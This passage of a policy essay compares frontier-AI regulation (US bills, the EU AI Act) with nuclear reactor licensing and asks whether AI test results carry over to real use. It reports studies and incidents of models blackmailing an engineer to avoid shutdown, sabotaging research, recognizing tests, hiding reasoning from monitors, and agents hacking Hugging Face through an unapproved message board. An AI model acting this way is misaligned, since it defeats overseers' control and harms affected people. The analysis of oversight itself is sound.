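Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without a fixed standard. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can find that such controls work as the company intended without concluding that the model is safe enough to release.

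The government can also test models before release, if companies agree. President Trump signed an order on advanced AI in June (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Under the resulting voluntary framework, companies may submit models up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). But US officials can also issue export-control directives. Bike4Mind reports that after one such directive, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was suspended on June 12.

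### Bills in Congress and European law

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July version would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties depending on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing.

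The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send regulators a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, normally by the time of release. The developer makes this judgment without waiting for approval, but regulators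 can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

| Rule or proposal | Status | May a company release or operate without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, but regulators can intervene |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, unless the government blocks the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only if the model meets federal standards and is not blocked |
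| MONITOR Act | Bill | No |
| NRC reactor licensing | Law | No |

### Withholding approval until a developer shows safety

These rules differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. A reactor designer that cannot satisfy section 50.43(e) does not get a license, even if nobody has shown that the design is dangerous. Under the European rules or the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model with questions still unanswered, and regulators would need grounds to stop it. An approval rule would have required Anthropic to persuade someone else that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher biology threshold or, if it was not, that its safeguards were good enough.

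The MONITOR Act comes closest to the NRC's approach, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already operates. But requiring approval only at release does not cover a model's use inside the company, where it may already be writing software and running experiments. The SAFE AI Act covers that stage. Approval at release also raises the problem Justice Douglas saw in Fermi 1, since the developer would already have paid to train the model and would press for permission to sell it.

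The best argument against an approval rule is that evidence goes out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models beat it the first time they were tested. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November. A regulator that repeated a long review for every version might still be studying one model when the next one was ready.

The NRC limits this burden by applying section 50.43(e) only to designs that are new in some respect. An AI regulator could likewise exempt minor updates, but it would need a reliable way to recognize them. Scores on single tasks would not be enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked much more alike on those scores than they were.

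## Whether AI test results carry over to real use

A regulator that had to approve AI models would need to know how well pre-release tests predict a model's behavior after release. Tests can support claims about uses that closely resemble them, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, especially if a model can recognize a test.

### The argument against relying on AI tests

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

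1. Scaled reactor tests carry over to the plant because known physical laws govern both.
2. No comparable theory connects an AI model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use.
3. AI tests therefore sample a model's behavior but do not put a limit on it.

The premise about reactors is mostly right, but it overstates the role of theory. Many of the formulas in a safety analysis code come directly from experiments, and the NRC accepts failure rates for TRISO fuel based on counts of failed particles, as long as the fuel stays within the tested conditions.

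An AI developer could also count failures and stay within the tested conditions, but would first have to know which conditions matter. Fuel engineers know that temperature and burnup matter for fuel. For an AI model, even the name it is given in a test can matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 was given a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

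The conclusion that tests put no limit on behavior is too strong. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a certain failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for tasks drawn from the same mix. But suppose that 1% of real tasks are of a kind the testers left out. The model could fail at every one of them, so the bound for real use is

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

or about 1 in 97. Even a million more tests of the familiar kinds could not bring it below 1 in 100.

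### Consistency on easy questions

An average score can also hide how often a model fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently.

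Most of that drop needs no special explanation. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right with a probability of

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

The result is still a useful warning for anyone who wants an agent to carry out many steps without supervision. It probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. A company could avoid most of these errors by using a model only for text, much as a reactor owner accepts an operating limit.

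### Training that carried over

The best evidence that something connects tests with use comes from experiments in which training in one setting changed behavior in a very different one. Kutasov and colleagues studied a known fault in Claude models, using fictional tests in which a model acting as an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

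| Added training | Tokens (pieces of text) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% or less |

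Training on advice was the least like the tests, because the model only discussed someone else's dilemma, while in the tests it faced the dilemma itself and could act. This training still worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like cases. The model could not have learned the test scenarios from the internet, because Anthropic published them after the model's initial training.

Fixes for known faults can carry over to larger models too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Reactor engineers do something similar when they run counterpart tests at several scales. But researchers had already identified all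 ten faults and knew how to measure them.

Regular trends in ability, like the one Mythos 5 followed, provide a different kind of support. But a trend in what models can do does not predict how they will behave, and forecasts of ability have often been wrong. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also say the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

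### Training that did not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on test-like cases improved test scores without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with newer methods. Reactor engineers face the same problem when a developer tunes a simulation code until it matches the experiments.

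OpenAI got a less encouraging result from documents about well-behaved AIs in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on documents about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In most of the chat tests, the two models trained on documents scored about the same. In tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

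These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI used a different model and a narrower set of documents, and left out safety training. But neither team could have calculated in advance which training would carry over. OpenAI had no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes led to better behavior, and Kutasov and colleagues admit they do not fully understand why their methods work. By contrast, APEX's designers could calculate before building the quarter-height model that events in it would take half as long as in the plant.

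In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The successes show that carry-over is possible, but a developer has to demonstrate it for each model and each kind of behavior.

### Models that recognize tests

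Unlike reactor fuel, an AI model may behave better because it is being tested. Some models can tell when they are in a test, and Anthropic has studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A good score may therefore mean that the model behaves well in general, or only when it notices a test. OpenAI raises this as a possible flaw in research on alignment training, since documents about AI safety might teach a model to recognize safety tests.

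More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. If a model recognizes that all 10,000 tests are tests, the testers learn almost nothing about what it does when it thinks the situation is real. More realistic tests help, as does reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor activity inside the model directly. This would be the closest AI counterpart to the sensors in a fuel rod, if researchers can learn to interpret the readings reliably.

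### Agents that went outside a test

Agents can also act outside the limits that testers meant to set. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report, found that the agents had coordinated over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title, about 1,200 agents were involved, each of which was supposed to work in a separate environment.

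Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the similar incidents with Claude models to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incidents are weak evidence about the versions that customers use. They do give good reason to require separate evidence that a test environment is safe.

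METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One proposed method is to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. This would work like a separate-effects test, and repeating it over many incidents might begin to supply the missing theory.

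### Identical copies and frequent releases

AI models are easier to test than TRISO fuel in one respect. Every copy of a model is the same, so a test of one copy applies to all the others, whereas TRISO manufacturers have to sample each batch for defects.

The disadvantage is common-cause failure. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake on one task in 10 million and handles 100 million tasks a day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten will occur each day, scattered among different users. But if many copies read the same trigger at once, such as a false news report, thousands could make the same mistake within an hour, a risk that the average failure rate would not reveal.

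A second copy of the model makes a poor monitor for the same reason. A different company's model would be better, but the two may share much of their training text. The Hugging Face incident also showed that copies can influence one another, so testers cannot safely count 1,200 agents as 1,200 independent trials.

Operating experience builds up much faster for AI than for reactors. A popular model may complete a million tasks in a day, and if none of them caused a certain failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate would be 3 in a million tasks. But this bound is valid only for failures that somebody would notice. A core meltdown sets off alarms, while a flaw that a model has hidden in a program could go unnoticed for months.

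By then the developer may have replaced the model. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists new Claude models in June, July and August, and two more had followed by the end of September. Experience with one version is evidence about the next only if the two are alike in relevant ways. Tests in China could count for Vogtle because engineers could check that both plants followed the same design. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values because their earlier training differed. So a developer cannot assume that an old model's good record applies to a new one, even if the final stage of training has not changed.

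### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and other critics object to comparing AI with nuclear power. They argue that physical evidence established the hazards of nuclear technology, while claims that AI could cause human extinction lack such evidence. They want engineering standards tied to the actual uses of AI systems.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) recount in *Fission for Algorithms* that fallout from the first nuclear test, in 1945, reached 46 US states within ten days, and that later illnesses in affected areas made the public wary of all radiation. Engineers could then study how a reactor might release radioactive material and whom it would harm. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way, and testers have no specified accidents to test for when nobody can describe the hazard.

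In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support the demand for standards tied to use, because a safety case applies only to a stated use. They also object to relying on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in testing.

People who fear a catastrophe answer that ignorance of the hazard is a reason to demand evidence first. Their worry does not depend on current models being dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The history of nuclear fallout partly supports this side, because people learned how far fallout spread by setting off bombs. A regulator that waited for equally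 solid proof of an AI catastrophe might not get it until one happened.

A rule that requires evidence must specify what the evidence should show. If it defines the hazard only as "something terrible", no test could satisfy it, and it would amount to a ban. The two sides disagree less about specific hazards. AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems, so a regulator could require evidence about cyberattacks without first settling whether AI could end humanity.

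Some AI safety researchers doubt the comparison for a different reason. Reactor engineers mostly manage complicated systems whose parts they understand, and those parts do not deliberately undermine the safeguards. An AI system may have few parts, but the main one is poorly understood, and either its users or the model itself may work against the safeguards. These researchers consider the risk closer to that of a disloyal employee. This difference weakens the case for copying failure rates and scaling methods from nuclear engineering, but it is still reasonable to ask a developer to show that its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

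### An AI version of section 50.43(e)

A rule modeled on the NRC's three showings might require a developer to demonstrate the following before release:

1. Each safeguard works for the uses that the developer allows, including when people or the model itself try to defeat it.
2. The effects of the safeguards on one another are acceptable, and no single trick or fault disables several of them.
3. Enough data exist to assess the methods used to predict the model's behavior over a sufficient range of normal use, misuse and specified failures, including long tasks and many copies working at once.

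For AI, the counterpart to testing a reactor with an equilibrium core is testing a model on long tasks and in large numbers of copies, since a short test of one newly started agent could miss the conditions in which the model will mostly run. Whether a developer could meet the rule today depends on what the model is for.

| Showing | Narrow tool, such as one that sorts invoices | General-purpose agent |
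|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard works | Yes | Partly |
| Safeguards do not undermine one another | Yes | Partly |
| Data support the predictions | Yes, within fixed limits | No |

The invoice tool could pass because its developer can restrict its inputs, check its outputs, and count errors on a realistic sample. As with TRISO fuel, counting failures within fixed limits would be enough, without a theory of how the model works.

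Developers of a general-purpose agent can already measure how often the model refuses forbidden requests and how often a monitor catches misuse. These measurements cover only known attacks, and attackers will look for others. Developers could also test all the safeguards together, but some interactions between them are hard to notice. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. The training would then weaken another safeguard, and a developer would need separate audits to find out.

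No developer could currently make the third showing for a general-purpose agent. The agent's range of uses has no clear boundary, and the experiments on alignment training have produced conflicting results about how far good behavior extends beyond the training. A strict regulator would have to refuse approval or limit the model to uses for which the developer had enough data. Such limits would let useful products reach the market but remove much of the generality that makes these models valuable.

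The rule could also allow a prototype, as the NRC's does. The developer would run the complete model for a small group of users, with extra monitoring and tight limits on what the model could access. The developer would not have to extrapolate from a weaker model, but would still learn little about rare failures or determined attackers from a few months with chosen users.
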